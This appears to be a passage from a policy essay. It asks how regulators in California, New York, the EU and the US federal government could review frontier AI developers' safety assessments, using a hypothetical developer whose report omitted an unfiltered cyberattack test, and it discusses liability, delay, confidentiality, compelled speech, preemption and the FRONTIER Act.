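How many people a regulator needs depends on what it asks them to do. A junior official could find the gap in Brindle's report by asking every developer whether it tested the model with its safeguards off and what happened. It is harder to decide whether 14 break-ins out of 20 in a simulation mean that real companies are in danger. The shortage of experts limits how many of those decisions a regulator can make well, but it doesn't explain why nobody in California or New York has the job of asking that first question.

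Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, said that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against what standards. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (Keith). He's right that staff can't apply a standard that doesn't exist, but reviewers can ask for missing evidence before anyone agrees on a standard for weighing it.

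### Approval as a shield

A regulator that approves an assessment might make it harder to hold the developer responsible later. In the US medical device case *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court decided that once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a device after its full review, patients generally couldn't sue the maker under state law over the device's safety. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented because she thought Congress had never meant to take those lawsuits away. If AI approvals worked like this, and an official approved Brindle's report without noticing the gap, the victims of a later cyberattack might have no claim against Brindle.

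But this depends on the statute's wording. The medical device law expressly bars states from imposing different safety requirements. The prescription drug law had no such clause, and a year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let an injured patient keep the damages she had won from a drug maker, even though the FDA had approved the drug's warning label.

None of the AI laws offers this kind of approval, and both California and New York preserve existing remedies. California's SB 813 comes closest to a shield, since a company can use a recognized audit as evidence in its defense. Lawmakers who wanted a reviewer without a shield could state that the reviewer's opinion doesn't affect liability, or that a developer loses any protection if it withheld evidence. The EPA's ratings worked roughly like that, since a "lack of objections" rating meant only that the reviewers had no objections.

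### Delay

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that the future will be safer if many people have AI, because more people can help society adapt to it. They compared this to cars, which became safer through better roads and seat-belt laws while people kept driving (Los Angeles Times). On this view, a review that delays a release also delays what society learns from it. The White House worries more about competition with other countries. One official told Spangler that conflicting state laws would undermine the country's ability to lead "in the global AI race".

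The comparison with cars supports outside review at least as well, because carmakers didn't enforce the seat-belt laws themselves. But outside review has the drawback of delay. When a model lasts only seven weeks, as Claude Opus 5.5 did, a 45-day review would take up nearly all of that time unless the company worked on the next model in parallel.

California, New York and the EU avoid the problem by not making anyone wait. The drawback is that people may already be using the model when someone finds a gap in the assessment. The EU's AI Office can still order changes at that point, but DIGIT and Cal OES can't. A compromise would be to review a model before release only if it has crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds or the developer has dropped a safeguard. For Brindle, the delay would be short in any case, because it has already run the missing test and only has to write it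 up.

### Leaks

Developers also argue that an assessment can contain details that would help attackers or competitors, and both state laws allow redactions for this reason. Brindle could argue that a full account of its unfiltered test would teach criminals how to break into networks.

But Brindle could publish the result, 14 out of 20, without explaining how the model did it. A bad score is embarrassing, and disclosing it may lose Brindle customers, but that doesn't make it a trade secret. Brindle could also give the details to a regulator in confidence, as it does in the EU.

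Confidential filing has risks too, because the material could be stolen from any office that holds it. The shared platform that Narayan suggests for the states would help protect documents but would do little for model weights. The AI Office can demand weights for an evaluation, and holding them would make it a target for spies. A regulator that only needs to know whether Brindle tested its model without filters should therefore ask for the results, not the weights.

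### Pressure from above

Whoever employs a reviewer may also be able to silence it. A political appointee ended the EPA's grades with a memo, and the NorthMet mine is a more direct example. In 2018 EPA staff wrote critical comments on Minnesota's draft water permit for the mine, under the Clean Water Act rather than Section 309. State officials had asked the EPA's regional office not to send written comments during the public comment period, so EPA staff read their criticism to the state over the phone. The written version became public in 2019. In 2023 the Minnesota Supreme Court sent the permit back to the state agency, partly because of how the agency had handled the EPA's comments.

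The same thing could happen to a reviewer of AI. DIGIT belongs to a department under the governor, and the AI Office belongs to the Commission, which also negotiates with the US government on trade. California also has money at stake. AI companies there attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. That investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a projected surplus (Los Angeles Times).

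Bonta sued OpenAI anyway. Voters elect him and James separately from their governors, which makes both harder to silence than an office inside a department. The EPA's experience suggests another protection, a legal duty to publish. Under Section 309 the EPA has to make its comments public, so people can at least notice when a review is missing or unusually mild. If DIGIT's managers told it to ignore Brindle's report, nobody outside would know, because DIGIT doesn't have to publish an opinion.

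Having several judges also helps, because an official in Albany can't stop one in Brussels from asking Brindle for its test results. But the two offices would have to know about each other's doubts, and the secrecy rules make that difficult.

### Compelled speech

A law that makes a company write about its own risks compels speech, which the First Amendment restricts in the United States. In his executive order of 11 December 2025 on state AI laws, President Trump told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may force AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

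NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, had already won a similar argument against another California law, which made online services assess whether their features could harm children and plan how to reduce the risk. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found that the duty to write these assessments probably violated the First Amendment, mainly because it made companies give opinions on whether content was harmful to children.

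The number of simulated networks that Brindle's model broke into is a fact, but whether the remaining risk is "acceptable" is closer to an opinion. US courts generally give states more room to require companies to disclose uncontroversial facts about their products, so a law that requires developers to report test results is probably safer in court than one that requires them to draw a conclusion. It's uncertain how a court would treat SB 53, which requires some of both, though a cyberattack is much further from protected speech than the content of a website is.

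The free-speech objection is more of a problem for laws that rely on developers to judge themselves than for those under which an outside reviewer publishes its own opinion, such as an EPA-style grade. If a state office wrote that Brindle's assessment was inadequate, Brindle could complain that the opinion was unfair, but not that anyone had forced it to say something.

### Whether states should judge at all

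Some federal officials and much of the technology industry object to states regulating AI developers. They want preemption, where federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Preemption requires a federal statute or an agency rule made under one. By December 2026, Congress had not passed a statute that displaces SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

The main argument for preemption is that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, and 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

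These figures cover AI laws of all kinds. The conflicts Schruers described at a Washington panel on 1 December concerned online age checks, where some states require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do so. The rules on catastrophic risk are much more uniform. Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises companies on these laws, thinks California, New York and Illinois have together created a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting. Brindle could write one model report for all three states.

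A better argument for having the federal government judge assessments is that a catastrophe wouldn't stop at a state border. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith). A single federal office could also hire a team of experts that no state could afford, and developers would have to explain themselves only once. But these are arguments for creating such an office, and most federal moves so far would have removed state rules without creating one.

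#### Federal moves since 2025

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC's Alan Butler replied that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an order alone can't do this, but a lawsuit or the loss of funds can still push a state to back down.

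Colorado may have given way under legal pressure. xAI and the Justice Department sued over its 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced the act with a milder law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. Utah gave way even earlier. In February the White House wrote to the state senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's frontier AI bill and considered it "unfixable", as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which would have required public safety plans and incident reports, had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia then unseated a state senator in the Republican primary and plans to reintroduce it.

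In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC disputes that the FTC has this power. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

In November the Justice Department also announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which takes over the work of the AI task force announced in January and coordinates the department's civil lawsuits over AI (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*). The department's memo puts more emphasis on criminals and foreign governments that misuse AI than on state laws, so it's unclear how many challenges to state laws will follow.

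#### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has come closest to a real replacement for the state laws with a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June 2026. It would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft would not have overridden laws such as Illinois's SB 315. But 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use it in court "to strike down state measures". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, complained that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

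On 23 July the pair introduced the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party, and the House referred it to committee (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. The bill would leave generally applicable laws in place, so Bonta could probably still bring a case like the one against OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law.

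In exchange, the bill would create an outside judge with a standard for whether a developer has done enough, which none of the three states has. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department. The verifier would continuously assess whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

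Brindle has the revenue to qualify, and if it had also spent enough, it would face a far tougher review than it does in California. The verifier could read Brindle's unredacted records at any time, including the unfiltered test. If the verifier decided that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model. Fourteen simulated break-ins would probably not be enough for that finding, and an unfavorable assessment of Brindle's safeguards is more likely. Penalties for violating the bill's rules on verification could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 90-day violation could cost $90 million.

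The bill shares some weaknesses with the audit laws. Brindle would hire its own verifier, and apart from licensing, the only check on this in the summary is a yearly report to Congress on how independent the verifiers are. The summary also includes a duty to publish the separate annual compliance audit, with redactions, but no such duty for the verifier's opinion.

Trahan is now rewriting the bill. On 19 November she released a summary of a version with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override weaker ones. The new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes.

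A federal floor would end the complaint about a federal ceiling, but someone would have to decide which law protects people more. That is easy for incident reporting, where New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter than California's 15 days. It is harder to say whether a state that published a grade for each assessment but required no verifier would be above or below the floor. Companies might also object that a floor leaves them with different rules in different states, which they wanted Congress to end.

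The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau and colleagues). That is still short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and Trump could veto whatever passes. At the panel on 1 December, Butler said he didn't expect a bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one in that time. Schruers expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. The California and New York laws will therefore probably still apply to models released in early 2027.
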